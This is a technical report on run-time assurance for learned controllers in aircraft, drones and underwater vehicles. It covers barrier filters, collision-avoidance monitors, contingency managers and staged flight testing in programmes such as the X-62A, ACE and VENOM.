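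NASA's work with the FAA on Auto GCAS led it to help draft ASTM F3269, an industry standard first published in October 2017. The standard sets out how to bound the flight behaviour of uncrewed aircraft that contain "complex functions", which Collins Aerospace takes to include learned components. The long-term goal is for the FAA to accept the monitors and architecture as sufficient, so that developers can change the complex function without recertifying the whole aircraft. This could be the standard's main attraction for engineers who expect to retrain a network.

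### Switching and filtering

Auto GCAS is a switching system, in which either the pilot or the backup has control. Switching is comparatively easy to analyse, but it is abrupt. If the monitor returns control as soon as the vehicle is back in the safe region, the learned controller may steer straight for the limit again, and control will pass rapidly back and forth. A latched design prevents this by keeping the backup in control until the vehicle meets a release condition, such as being a set distance from the limit, but it interrupts the mission for longer.

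A filter stays active all the time. It passes the proposed command if that command satisfies a barrier condition, and otherwise replaces it with the closest one that does. The usual condition is

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*a* · *h*,

where *h* is positive in safe states and *a* is a constant that the engineers choose. The margin may shrink, but the smaller it is, the more slowly it has to shrink. With *a* = 1 per second, a margin of 10 metres may fall by at most 10 metres per second, and a margin of 1 metre by at most 1. At zero it may not fall at all.

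For the braking vehicle, working out d*h*/d*t* turns the condition into a minimum braking rate of *b*(1 − *a* · *h*/*v*). The table compares this filter with an ideal switch that acts without delay, assuming the vehicle is still moving at 30 metres per second when it reaches each distance.

| Distance to obstacle (m) | Margin *h* (m) | Braking imposed by switch (m/s²) | Minimum braking imposed by filter (m/s²) |
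|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 105 | 15 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 95 | 5 | 0 | 4.2 |
| 90 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The filter starts to act at a margin of 30 metres and increases the braking gradually. A larger *a* would make it act later and more sharply.

The choice of *h* matters more than the choice of *a*. If the engineers had used the distance *d* alone as the margin, again with *a* = 1, the filter would have allowed 30 metres per second until the obstacle was 30 metres away, although the vehicle needs 90 metres to stop. Every command would have satisfied the condition until meeting it required more braking than the vehicle has. A barrier condition therefore protects the vehicle only if *h* accounts for what the brakes, engines or control surfaces can do.

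### A filter on a fighter aircraft

In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested a related method on the X-62A, the modified F-16 that earlier flew the XQ-58A's algorithms. They believe this was the first flight of a control method based on barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. The method supervised a human pilot, not a neural network.

Their software, Guardrails, mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

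command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × backup's command,

where *λ* = exp(−*β* · *h*) while *h* is positive, and 1 otherwise. The constant *β* determines how early the backup begins to have an effect. Far from any limit *λ* is close to 0 and the pilot notices nothing. Suppose *λ* has risen to 0.25, the pilot asks for a roll of 20 degrees per second to the right and the backup wants the same rate to the left. The aircraft then rolls right at 10 degrees per second.

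The software calculates *h* by simulating the backup manoeuvre, a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, and taking the smallest margin along the predicted path. Unlike a conventional barrier filter, blending does not require calculating how that margin changes with each of the model's eight state variables.

At 100 metres per second and a bank angle of 45 degrees, such a turn takes about 32 seconds and has a radius of about a kilometre. The aircraft flies faster than that, so its turn is wider at the same bank angle. A monitor that relies on this backup has to predict much further ahead than the 12 seconds in the earlier example.

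In September 2024 the researchers flew five flights with 14 test points, which covered limits on load, altitude and position, and combinations of them. The pilot tried to break the limits. In one test he tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend through a floor of 18,700 feet, and Guardrails kept the aircraft between the two. All 14 test points succeeded. If they were independent trials of the same kind, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would still be about 19%.

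A guarantee can depend on the model used to prove it. In one case, the load had to stay between 0.2 and 4 g. In the researchers' model, the load follows the command with a delay but never overshoots, so clipping the command was enough to guarantee the limit. The real aircraft exceeded the limit by fractions of a g. This was harmless here, but a programme whose limit is the load at which the structure breaks would need to leave a margin for overshoot.

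### Boeing's collision-avoidance network

Assured Autonomy's work on collision avoidance gave run-time assurance around a learned planner a full test. Collins Aerospace's 2020 slides list collision avoidance as a challenge problem for Phase 2. The aircraft had to keep the required separation from another aircraft "given assumptions about traffic behavior".

Boeing supplied the learned planner. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) describes a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons. It receives eight numbers, including the speed and heading of its own aircraft and the intruder, and has to steer around the intruder and return to the original route. Reinforcement learning needs a great many attempts, so the researchers trained the network on a fast two-dimensional model instead of a detailed aircraft simulator. Training took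 100 million steps, or about three years of simulated flight.

They deliberately gave the model less ability to manoeuvre than the Cessna 208 Caravan that would fly the plans:

| | Training model | Cessna 208 |
|---|---|---|
| Airspeed (m/s) | 50 to 100 | 31 to 100 |
| Acceleration along the path (m/s²) | −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.8 to 0.5 |
| Maximum turn rate (degrees per second) | 3 | 5 |

At 100 metres per second, the model's tightest turn has a radius of about 1.9 kilometres, while the Cessna's is about 1.1 kilometres. The aircraft should therefore be able to fly any plan that is possible in the model. This margin covers only the aircraft's own motion and gives no protection if the intruder does something the model leaves out. In the model, there was a single intruder that did not react or change its intentions, and both aircraft's positions and speeds were known perfectly.

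Connecting the network directly to the aircraft's controls was unreliable and caused oscillations. The researchers instead ran the network and the model forward together to produce a path of 20 waypoints, 20 seconds apart, for the existing autopilot to follow. Producing the whole path took less than 60 milliseconds. This design makes run-time assurance easier because a monitor can examine the whole path before the aircraft flies it.

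In more than 10,000 simulated encounters with random starting conditions, the network avoided the conflict and returned to its route 98% of the time. Osipychev and colleagues called the number of failures relatively high and concluded that the network needed a safety layer. The remaining 2% includes every encounter in which the aircraft could not return to its route while keeping a safe distance, so it is not a collision rate. The simulation was also set up to make conflicts likely.

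In most of the failures, the aircraft started so close to the intruder, and at such an angle, that the conflict was probably unavoidable. These encounters probably began outside the recoverable set, where a backup would also fail and only an earlier warning could help. Because the network and a backup would fail in many of the same encounters, multiplying the network's 2% failure rate by the backup's failure rate would not give a valid estimate of how often both would fail. The paper does not report how many of the failures a backup could have prevented.

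### What happened in flight

Boeing flew the network on a full-scale aircraft in 2021 at Grant County International Airport in Washington State. Osipychev and colleagues left the flight data to a separate paper, but they report how closely simulated flights followed the planned path in four encounters, with an intruder crossing from the left, crossing from the right, approaching head-on and flying the same course. In all four, the autopilot made up for the differences between the training model and the aircraft.

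Cofer shows how Collins Aerospace's safety layer worked in a demonstration with two Boeing aircraft. The intruder broadcast its position by ADS-B radio. When an alert sounded, both the network and a conventional backup planner produced an avoidance plan. The run-time assurance software then predicted the intruder's path and the test aircraft's path under each plan. It assessed whether each plan would keep the test aircraft well clear of the intruder and selected one for the autopilot.

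The cases included ordinary encounters from several directions, a moving area of bad weather and a deliberately defective network. In another case, the system replanned during the encounter so that the monitor could assess a longer period. Cofer's slides do not give the separation distances, the number of runs or how often the software rejected a good plan.

The planted defect is a better test here than it was in the taxiing trial, because this monitor predicts the outcome of a plan and does not need to recognise the cause of an error. A path that passes too close to the intruder fails the check whether the cause is too little training data or the head-on defect that formal analysis found. The result would still be more convincing with a range of defects, including some that produce plans only slightly too close to the intruder.

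Cofer, in *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns*, says the techniques were used to guarantee the absence of unintended behaviour in the collision-avoidance system. That is reasonable if it means that the monitor will stop any unsafe plan from the network as long as the predictions are right, but it cannot mean that the network itself has no unintended behaviour. Collins Aerospace made the same distinction in its earlier slides, which say that the learned component may still behave unexpectedly and that the architecture is there to keep this from affecting safety.

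### Whether the backup is any simpler

Collins Aerospace also raised the most serious objection to its own approach. Run-time assurance reduces verification work only if the monitor and the backup are easier to verify than the learned component, and it is not obvious that engineers can always build such a pair.

For collision avoidance, checking a path is probably easier than finding a good one. The monitor compares predicted positions with a minimum distance, and a programmer can write requirements for that. The backup planner, like the learned planner, has to find a good path. A backup that flies one fixed manoeuvre is simpler to verify, but the manoeuvre may not suit every encounter.

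For the taxiing aircraft, the answer depends on the other sensors available. The Collins team used three conventional estimates of the distance from the centreline, none of which relies on a neural network. One integrated the velocity from satellite navigation, another looked for the line in the camera image by its edges and pattern, and the third integrated the acceleration measured on board. But an opponent can jam satellite navigation, a shadow that misleads the network may also confuse an edge detector, and integrated acceleration drifts quickly. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared produces a position error of 2 metres after 20 seconds, which is the aircraft's entire allowance.

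The team planned to use formal specifications to automatically generate the software that chooses between these estimates, with a proof that the software is correct. The proof would cover the selection logic but not the accuracy of the estimates.

The objection is strongest for off-road driving. If a network predicts the ground beyond a crest and wrongly labels a ditch as drivable, a monitor can reject the prediction only if it can detect the ditch another way. Otherwise, it has to treat all unseen ground as dangerous and limit the speed so that the vehicle can stop within the distance its sensors cover. That rule is easy to verify, but it gives up the extra speed that engineers added the network to achieve.

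*Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) lists the evidence that a barrier filter around a neural controller would need under MIL-HDBK-516C, the US military's airworthiness criteria. Engineers would have to justify the safety constraints, the models of the vehicle and its disturbances, the known delays and the derivation of each barrier function. They would also have to show that the filter can satisfy all the barrier functions at once. For instance, an altitude ceiling and a terrain limit may leave no acceptable command over high ground.

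This is a lot of work, but it is ordinary engineering and never requires anyone to interpret the network's weights. Engineers can also retrain the network without repeating the filter's safety proof, although they would need to check whether the filter now intervenes more often. However, the evidence covers only the hazards that the filter's constraints rule out. A geofence filter, for example, keeps an aircraft inside its area but does not prevent it from running out of fuel. Rowanhill and colleagues therefore find that the evidence would only partly satisfy the criterion that software must not contribute to hazards.

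### Where the guarantee ends

A run-time assurance proof shows that the vehicle stays safe if the sensors, the model and the assumptions about others are right. Each of these conditions can fail in service.

The assumption about other aircraft is the most fragile. If the monitor predicts that an intruder flying at 100 metres per second will continue straight, but the intruder turns at 3 degrees per second, it will be about 370 metres from its predicted position after 12 seconds. Designers can allow for this by assuming the worst turn another aircraft might make, but they then have to decide how sharp that turn could be. For the Have Leash formation flight, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* requires safety only for "reasonable lead aircraft dynamics".

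Wrong sensor data can cause both the monitor and the backup to fail. If an intruder is 500 metres closer than its reported position, at a closing speed of 100 metres per second, the system has lost 5 of its 12 seconds. Both of Collins's plan assessments used the same broadcast position, so comparing the two plans would not reveal the error. The system would not detect an aircraft that transmits nothing, and a hostile aircraft has good reason not to transmit. A military version would need its own radar or camera to detect other aircraft, and if a neural network interprets the images, the safety layer again depends on a learned component.

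The vehicle may also behave differently from its model, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that a significant difference invalidates safety guarantees. The Guardrails model treats the aircraft as a single point and leaves out wind. In the 32-second turn described above, the aircraft comes closest to a boundary ahead of it after about 16 seconds. By then, a wind of 10 metres per second towards the boundary would have carried it about 160 metres further than the model predicts.

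Engineers can add a margin for each of these errors. In the collision example, adding 370 metres for an unexpected turn and 200 metres for position errors would increase the required distance from 1,200 to 1,770 metres. The monitor would then reject many plans that would have kept the aircraft safely apart, particularly in busy airspace. The margins also have to be based on measurements, because a backup that starts outside its recoverable set may fail even if its software is correct.

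Testing the safety layer with the actual network may produce few interventions, mostly in response to errors the network makes often. The Have Leash plan therefore included separate flights in which a script replaced the network. The script can fly the aircraft towards the other aircraft or the geofence at chosen speeds and angles, so testers can measure how much margin remains each time the safety layer intervenes.

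## Choosing the best response when something goes wrong

Run-time assurance needs a response to switch to, and stopping often looks safest. In July 2025, an autonomous boat stalled during a US Navy test off California, and another autonomous boat hit it while officials were trying to fix a software fault, Reuters reported the following month. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone on Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the second boat approaching at high speed, riding over the stationary boat's foredeck and apparently continuing on its course. By these accounts the first boat stopped unexpectedly, not as a contingency response, but a boat that stopped on purpose in the same place would be just as easy to hit.

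Stopping has other drawbacks. An underwater vehicle that surfaces at every alarm abandons its mission and may show an opponent where it is. A ground vehicle that halts in the open is an easier target, and a fixed-wing aircraft in flight cannot stop. The contingency manager, the software that chooses the response, therefore has to compare the risk of each response with the risk of carrying on.

### Normal, slow or halt

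In the Collins Aerospace taxiing demonstration, the contingency manager could give three speed commands: normal, slow and halt. It relied on the three conventional estimates of the distance from the centreline described in the previous section. A selector continually picked the estimate with the highest confidence:

- Satellite navigation was the preferred source.
- The camera-based line detector took over if satellite navigation was unavailable or had the larger error. It also reset the satellite-based position, which drifts as small velocity errors add up.
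- The inertial estimate was for use only when both of the others were unavailable, and it started from the best estimate they had left.

The contingency manager then considered where the aircraft was and where it would come to rest if it braked.

A fourth monitor checked whether the camera image resembled the network's training data, so that the aircraft could recover from a temporary slow or halt command. This modest use suits the weaknesses of novelty monitors. If the monitor wrongly classifies an unfamiliar image as familiar, the aircraft speeds up too soon, but the position monitors can intervene again.

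Slowing reduces needless stops because it shortens the stopping distance. Suppose the aircraft taxis at 10 metres per second, can brake at 2 metres per second squared and points 3 degrees away from the centreline. It needs 25 metres to stop and drifts 1.3 metres sideways while stopping. To keep it within the 2-metre limit, the contingency manager has to order a halt once the aircraft is 0.7 metres off the line. At 5 metres per second the aircraft needs 6.25 metres to stop and drifts 0.3 metres, so the manager can wait to order the halt until the aircraft is 1.7 metres off.

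If the aircraft is 0.5 metres off the line when the trouble starts and holds its speed, the network has 0.4 seconds to correct its estimate before the aircraft must halt. Braking to 5 metres per second instead gives the network just over 3 seconds. In that time the aircraft may also pass the shadow that caused the error, and the monitors' uncertainty may fall.

To create a defect, the team trained the network only on morning images and ran it at 16:00. The monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe. In a noon test of a network trained only on afternoon images, the system issued slow and halt commands based on the predicted distance from the centreline. These defects were realistic because the Berkeley researchers had found that TaxiNet's performance depended on the time of day.

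However, Collins Aerospace does not report the distances, the number of runs or the number of stops in these tests, so it is unclear whether the slow command prevented any unnecessary stops. A direct test would run the same defective network with and without the slow command and compare how often the aircraft stops.

### Comparing the expected costs

An example with invented costs shows how a contingency manager could choose between the three commands. Let *p* be the probability that the aircraft leaves the pavement if it continues at normal speed, and let such an accident cost 100 units. The expected costs are:

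- continue: 100*p*
- slow: 1 + 30*p*
- halt: 5

Slowing causes a loss of 1 unit from delay and removes 70% of the expected damage. Halting removes all of the expected damage but causes a loss of 5 units, because the aircraft blocks the runway. Slowing has a lower expected loss than continuing when 100*p* exceeds 1 + 30*p*, which means *p* is above 1/70, or about 0.014. Halting has a lower expected loss than slowing when 1 + 30*p* exceeds 5, which means *p* is above about 0.13.

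Now suppose another aircraft is about to land on the same runway, so the loss from halting is 20. The first aircraft should still slow when *p* reaches 0.014, but halt only when *p* exceeds 19/30, or about 0.63.

| Probability *p* | Cost of continuing | Cost of slowing | Best command if halting costs 5 | Best command if halting costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 1.3 | Continue | Continue |
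| 0.05 | 5 | 2.5 | Slow | Slow |
| 0.2 | 20 | 7 | Halt | Slow |
| 0.7 | 70 | 22 | Halt | Halt |

At a probability of 0.2, the right command depends entirely on what is happening elsewhere on the runway, so no improvement to the monitor could determine which command to choose.

The manager also needs a value for *p*, which an alarm alone does not supply. In the earlier example, the monitor's 1% false-alarm rate led to about ten false alarms for each true one, so the probability of a harmful shift after an alarm is about 0.09. If every such shift would cause an accident, the expected loss is 9 for continuing, 3.7 for slowing and 5 for halting, so the aircraft should slow. If a second monitor with the same error rates and independent errors also raises an alarm, the probability rises to 0.91, and halting is best even if its expected loss is 20. Two monitors that share a camera are unlikely to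 have independent errors, so a second alarm from the same image provides much less evidence.

Averages can hide unacceptable risks. When responses are compared by average harm, enough small delays can outweigh one accident, which is a questionable trade if the accident could kill someone. A programme can first rule out any response whose risk of death is above a fixed limit, then compare the average harm of the rest.

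### Diagnosing a damaged thruster

A vehicle can slow or halt without identifying what has gone wrong. If it can identify the fault, it may be able to compensate and carry on. Vanderbilt's team tested this in simulation with funding from Assured Autonomy. In *Fault-Adaptive Autonomy in Systems with Learning-Enabled Components* (2021), Stojcsics, Boursinos and colleagues used a model of the BlueROV2, a small underwater vehicle with four thrusters for horizontal motion and two for vertical.

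The fault detector is a neural network with 13 inputs: the command to each thruster, each thruster's measured speed and the commanded change of heading. Every second, it outputs one of 22 diagnoses. One means the vehicle is healthy and one covers the vertical thrusters. The other 20 each specify a horizontal thruster and its remaining efficiency, either below 50% or in one of four bands between 50% and 90%.

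An assurance monitor then uses conformal prediction to produce two numbers. Credibility measures how well the readings match training examples of the chosen diagnosis, and confidence measures how poorly they match every other diagnosis. The vehicle accepts the diagnosis if

0.9 × credibility − 0.3 × confidence > −0.1.

The score subtracts confidence so that the vehicle rejects a diagnosis when the readings resemble no known fault. None of the other diagnoses fits such readings either, so confidence is close to 1 while credibility is close to 0, and the score is about −0.3.

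If the vehicle accepts a diagnosis of a mild fault in a horizontal thruster, it turns down the opposite thruster to match. For example, if the right rear thruster works at 63%, the vehicle assumes 65%, the middle of the band, and runs the left rear thruster at that level to hold its heading. If the fault is severe, it switches off both thrusters, which halves the horizontal thrust. It does not compensate for faults in the vertical thrusters, but surfaces if warnings about them persist.

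If a diagnosis is rejected, the system treats the vehicle as healthy. In terms of the cost example, the vehicle always continues when the diagnosis is uncertain. That avoids needless changes to the thrusters, but near an obstacle it might be better to slow down until the diagnosis is clearer.

### What the thruster study found

The study used more than 400 simulated runs, including 349 to train and calibrate the system. The researchers then tested 20 different faults three times each, on a mission with five waypoints, sharp turns and a 150-second limit.

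On its own, the detector was right 84.05% of the time in the test missions. Stojcsics and colleagues report that the acceptance rule sorted right diagnoses from wrong ones with a recall of 98.37% and an accuracy of 93.85%. Out of every 100 diagnoses, the rule rejected about 11 of the roughly 16 wrong ones and only one or two of the 84 right ones. It accepted about five wrong ones, which made up 5.5% of all the diagnoses it accepted.

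Filtering by the network's own output confidence worked much worse. A 99% threshold rejected 81% of the diagnoses, even though most of the rejected ones were correct.

Before the test missions, the detector had scored 92.6% on held-out data. That figure was probably too high, because the researchers shuffled the one-second samples before splitting them, so almost identical samples from one run could end up in both the training and held-out sets. The test missions also had sharper turns, which probably lowered the detector's score there.

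| | Healthy vehicle | Damaged, no reallocation | Damaged, with reallocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missions not completed | Not reported | 27 of 60 | 6 of 60 |
| Average time to complete | 88.67 s | 90.55 s | 88.21 s |
| Average tracking error | 1.69 m | 5.75 m | 1.63 m |

The paper's summary table swaps the figures for the healthy vehicle and for reallocation, so the values here follow its detailed results. The drop in failures from 27 to 6 is the most important result. The times are not very informative because they exclude the missions that the vehicle could not complete. The tracking errors are not quite comparable, because the 5.75-metre figure includes failed missions while the 1.63-metre figure excludes the two faults that the vehicle could not overcome. Including those faults raises the error with reallocation to 1.99 metres, still about a third of the error without it.

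All six remaining failures followed a severe fault in a rear thruster. The system responded within about two seconds, so slow diagnosis was not the cause. Switching off both rear thrusters reduced the tracking error from about 12 metres to about 5, but the vehicle still could not finish in time. It needed a different plan, such as a shorter route or a return home. Some other faults hardly needed a response. With a front thruster at 86.5% efficiency, the tracking error was 1.75 metres without reallocation and 1.78 metres with it.

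The team later added such changes of plan. Vanderbilt University's *BlueROV2 Autonomy* describes software that predicts whether the commanded heading leads to a collision or a forbidden zone. If the danger is immediate, the vehicle makes an emergency stop and then rises straight to the surface. If the danger builds up gradually, the vehicle can skip a waypoint or return home. The page gives no results for these choices. Both it and the study describe simulated missions, although the software can also run on the real vehicle.

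The 2021 software also responds in stages, much like the taxiing aircraft. While the vehicle follows a pipeline, a monitor checks how closely the sonar images resemble the training data. If the resemblance weakens, the vehicle slows to its minimum speed. If it weakens further, the vehicle stops updating its estimate of the pipe's position. The vehicle returns to full speed when the images look normal again.

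### Searching for the best switching rule

In these systems, engineers chose the responses and most of the switching rules by hand. In *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Miller, Zeitler and colleagues looked for the switching rule that keeps the vehicle safe while best meeting a second goal, such as using the untrusted controller as often as possible.

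They first showed that two common rules fall short. One lets the untrusted controller continue as long as its predicted path is safe for a fixed time ahead, even if the backup could no longer recover at the end of that time. The other switches to the backup when the vehicle would leave the backup's recoverable set, which is safe but can be too cautious. For example, if the untrusted controller can steer through a gap but the backup cannot, the vehicle would be outside the recoverable set while in the gap, so the rule would never let it enter, even if the untrusted controller got through every time.

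The alternative is to train the switching rule by reinforcement learning with a very large penalty for entering an unsafe state:

penalty = *r* / (*γ*ⁿ(1 − *γ*)).

Here *r* is the largest reward for one step, *γ* is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and *n* is the number of possible states. The rewards in a run add up to at most *r*/(1 − *γ*). A fixed rule that reaches an unsafe state does so in fewer than *n* steps, because otherwise it would return to an earlier state and repeat the same loop for ever. The penalty, even after discounting, is therefore larger than the most the run could earn. Miller and colleagues prove that if the best achievable total is zero or more, the rule that achieves it is safe and is the best of all safe rules.

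The experiments used the number of steps in a run in place of *n*. With 400 steps, *γ* = 0.995 and a reward of 1 per step, the penalty is about 1,485, while the discounted rewards can never total more than 200.

In the simulated tests, vehicles and aircraft followed a leader. The table compares how much of the time the learned switching rule and a rule based on reachability analysis left the untrusted controller in charge, averaged over 100 randomised runs.

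| Scenario | Learned rule | Reachability rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 65.3% | 19.5% |
| Following a turning leader | 56.6% | 7.4% |
| The same, with an obstacle | 52.5% | 77.9% |
| Aircraft flying among obstacles | 89.0% | 48.1% |
| Four followers with an obstacle | 46.8% | 53.8% |

The learned rule did better in three scenarios and worse in two, where training had evidently found a safe rule but not the best one. It was also faster, taking 6 milliseconds per decision with four followers, compared with 876 for reachability analysis.

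Neither rule caused a safety violation in these runs, so the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is about 3% per run for each scenario. The proof does not lower that bound, because it applies to the optimal rule and training only approximates it. The learned rule is a neural network with more than 500,000 parameters even for cruise control, so engineers would have to verify another learned component in the part of the system that is supposed to be simple. The rule also depends on how the untrusted controller behaved during training. If engineers retrain that controller, the new version may no longer get through the gap, whereas a rule based on the recoverable set would still protect the vehicle.

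A programme should reward the mission result it wants and treat time under the untrusted learned controller as a by-product, because using that controller more is not always the right goal. When Miller and colleagues rewarded the cruise-control system for staying in a zone behind the leader, rather than for using the untrusted controller, it used that controller only 5.6% of the time and followed slightly more closely.

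### Several hazards at once

Vanderbilt's detector assumes that only one thruster has failed. Four horizontal thrusters with five levels of damage each give 20 single faults, but 150 combinations of two. Detecting double faults would require training data that covers all 150 combinations, and many of them may leave no pair of healthy thrusters to balance.

A fixed order of priority avoids listing every combination. Ancel, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*, tested this approach at NASA on an eight-rotor drone with an ordinary commercial autopilot. Separate software watched for hazards and passed on the most urgent response:

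| Priority | Response | Hazards that trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Land immediately | Loss of navigation, low battery, high risk to people below |
| 2 | Fly to an assigned landing point | Loss of the pilot's radio link, moderate risk to people below |
| 3 | Hover | An obstacle within 50 feet |

The software estimated the risk to people below by combining the likelihood of losing control with the probability that the falling drone would hurt someone. It treated any other alert as certain. In 61 flights, the software only recorded what it would have done, and in 54 more it commanded the aircraft. The buildings and crowds were virtual, and the researchers simulated a strong wind to raise the assumed risk of losing control.

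The software followed its priorities correctly in the flights that Ancel and colleagues describe, but two of its decisions show the limits of a fixed order of priorities. In one flight, the drone was in a narrow gap between two virtual buildings, above a dense virtual crowd. The software selected an immediate landing, which would have brought the drone down in the crowd it was meant to protect. That may be better than an uncontrolled fall, but flying on to an empty area might have been better still. In another flight, the software called for an immediate landing because the battery was low, but the pilot took over and flew the drone back towards its launch point to land. The battery probably had enough charge for this, since the alarm threshold was 200 seconds of remaining flight time.

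Two safety systems on the same vehicle may also conflict. When the telemetry signal weakened during one flight, the autopilot's built-in failsafe sent the drone towards a landing point before the research software had reacted to a nearby virtual building. The pilot had to resolve the conflict. NASA's next tests were to examine how such software should coordinate with a separate collision-avoidance system.

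### Lost links and changing costs

When a drone loses its radio link, no pilot can correct a poor choice. Flying to an assigned landing point is reasonable for a civil drone that rarely loses its link. If a military drone always did the same, an opponent could end its mission by jamming the radio. NASA's software let the drone fly to its landing point only if navigation was working properly, but always let it land immediately. An opponent who jammed both the radio and satellite navigation could therefore force the drone down wherever it was.

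The drawbacks of each response also change from one mission to the next, and sometimes within a mission. Surfacing has few drawbacks for an underwater vehicle during a pipeline inspection, but it could be the worst available choice near a hostile coast. Stojcsics and colleagues partly allow for this by letting each mission file set its own limits and exit strategy. However, low battery always has the highest priority and always sends the vehicle to the surface.

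A programme can update costs more easily when the rule states them explicitly than when the rule is learned. In the runway example, an operator could change the cost of halting from 5 to 20 and see at once that the threshold rises from 0.13 to 0.63. A rule trained by reinforcement learning has its costs built into the reward, so changing them means training and testing a new network. Operators who expect their priorities to change during a mission therefore have good reason to prefer explicit costs and thresholds, even if a learned rule performs better in the scenarios it was trained on.

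## Moving from simulation to exercises, and retesting after each software change

Defence programmes usually expose new autonomy to real conditions in stages, from simulation to exercises with crewed forces, so that they find most faults while those faults cost little and endanger nobody. Between 2022 and 2026, several US programmes took AI-controlled aircraft through most of these stages. They also kept changing the software, and after each change someone had to decide how much of the earlier testing was still valid.

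### What each stage can reveal

Hardware in the loop means running the autonomy on the real flight computer, with its real connections, while a simulator models the flight. A surrogate is a vehicle that stands in for the final one, such as a modified fighter with a safety pilot aboard. The table gives one reasonable sequence for moving from simulation to exercises.

| Stage | What it can reveal that earlier stages cannot | Evidence that should permit the next stage |
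|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Bad decisions, across thousands of scenarios | The required success rate in scenarios drawn from the hazard analysis, and a failure search that has proved it can find known faults |
| Hardware in the loop | Delays, overloaded processors, mismatched units | The same behaviour as in simulation, including when testers inject delays and faults |
| Surrogate with a safety pilot | Errors in the simulator's model of the vehicle, the air and the sensors | Flights that match the predictions, and a disengagement system that testers have triggered in flight |
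| Uncrewed vehicle on a restricted range | Problems with launch, recovery and radio links when nobody aboard can take over | Safe responses to lost links and failed parts on the actual vehicle |
| Exercise with crewed forces | Crowded airspace, overloaded operators, misunderstandings between crews and software | Results from enough sorties to support a fielding decision |

A few trials without an accident are weak grounds for moving on. Checking whether the team predicted the results is more informative. If the simulator predicts that two aircraft will pass 900 metres apart, give or take 50, and they pass at 700, the simulator is wrong about something, even if the flight stayed within every safety limit. The team should find the error before it lets the aircraft fly closer together.

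Programmes can also mix stages. In live-virtual-constructive testing, real vehicles share a scenario with simulated ones, some flown by people and some by software. Hitting a simulated aircraft does no damage, so testers can try encounters that would otherwise be too dangerous. But a simulated aircraft doesn't reflect radar, so the test system has to send the real vehicle the aircraft's position or an artificial sensor reading. This leaves the vehicle's own sensors untested.

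### The X-62A: from simulated dogfights to real ones

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE) produced the fullest public record of learned controllers moving from simulation to flight. The programme began with the dogfight, a one-on-one fight within sight of the opponent. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) explains that pilots must master basic dogfight manoeuvres before moving on to missions such as escorting other aircraft.

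The AlphaDogfight Trials took place entirely in simulation. The teams' agents fought agents supplied by DARPA, agents from other finalists and expert human pilots. The agent in the 2021 paper switched between several policies as the fight developed. Each policy was trained by reinforcement learning and specialised in one aspect of an engagement.

The ACE teams went through software simulation, then hardware in the loop and further modelling, before live flight, according to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by an Air Force test pilot. In early December 2022 they uploaded their software to the X-62A at Edwards Air Force Base in California and flew it several times over several days. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that the move from simulated to real F-16s took less than three years.

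Two safeguards made these flights possible. Safety pilots on board could disengage the AI independently, and the aircraft had a safety trip system like the envelope trips later used on the XQ-58A. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory called the trip system the key to fast testing because it let the team fly an agent, update it with the flight data and fly the new version within hours, without airworthiness or safety problems. The same official said live flights were critical for checking how far reality differed from the simulator.

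The programme made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 (DefenseScoop, 2024). According to the Air Force's account in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), the risk increased as the X-62A flew against crewed F-16s, first in defensive manoeuvres and then in offensive ones, including nose-to-nose approaches. The aircraft came as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was the closing speed, they were just over a second apart, which left a safety pilot very little time to notice and correct a mistake.

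Over the 21 flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, or nearly 5,000 per flight on average. The Air Force has not said how many of those lines belonged to the agents and how many to the interfaces or safeguards. The count is also a poor measure of retraining, because a team can change every weight in a network without editing a line of code.

Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to use the disengagement switch during the dogfights. Even if a single unchanged agent had flown all 21 flights without needing it, the 95% upper bound on the chance of needing it would be about 13% per flight. The software kept changing, so this bound does not strictly apply. The Air Force appears not to have published how often the automatic trips acted. The flights are good evidence that a team can safely test learned agents in a fighter with independent safeguards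 around them, but much weaker evidence of any one agent's reliability.

The X-62A tests also left out much of what makes air combat difficult. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* notes that they did not include real-world sensors, contested environments, non-cooperative adversaries or missions other than air-to-air. The agents therefore did not have to find an opponent who was trying to hide from their sensors. The teams also worked with a fixed set of observations, actions and tasks. DARPA's *ACE* web page says the combat demonstrations continued in 2024.

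### VENOM and combat beyond visual range

The X-62A is one of a kind, so only one team can fly at a time. The Viper Experimentation and Next-generation Operations Model (VENOM), run jointly by the Air Force and DARPA, converts operational F-16s into similar test aircraft. DVIDS's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (2026) describes the stages of testing at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Simulation began in 2024, and months of ground tests checked the engines, new equipment and instruments. Piloted flights started in June 2026 to confirm that the modified aircraft still flew properly, and an AI agent first took control in July.

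Flying the modified aircraft by hand first lets testers find problems with the new equipment before an agent takes control. If an agent controlled the first flight and the aircraft handled badly, they could not tell whether the agent or the equipment was responsible.

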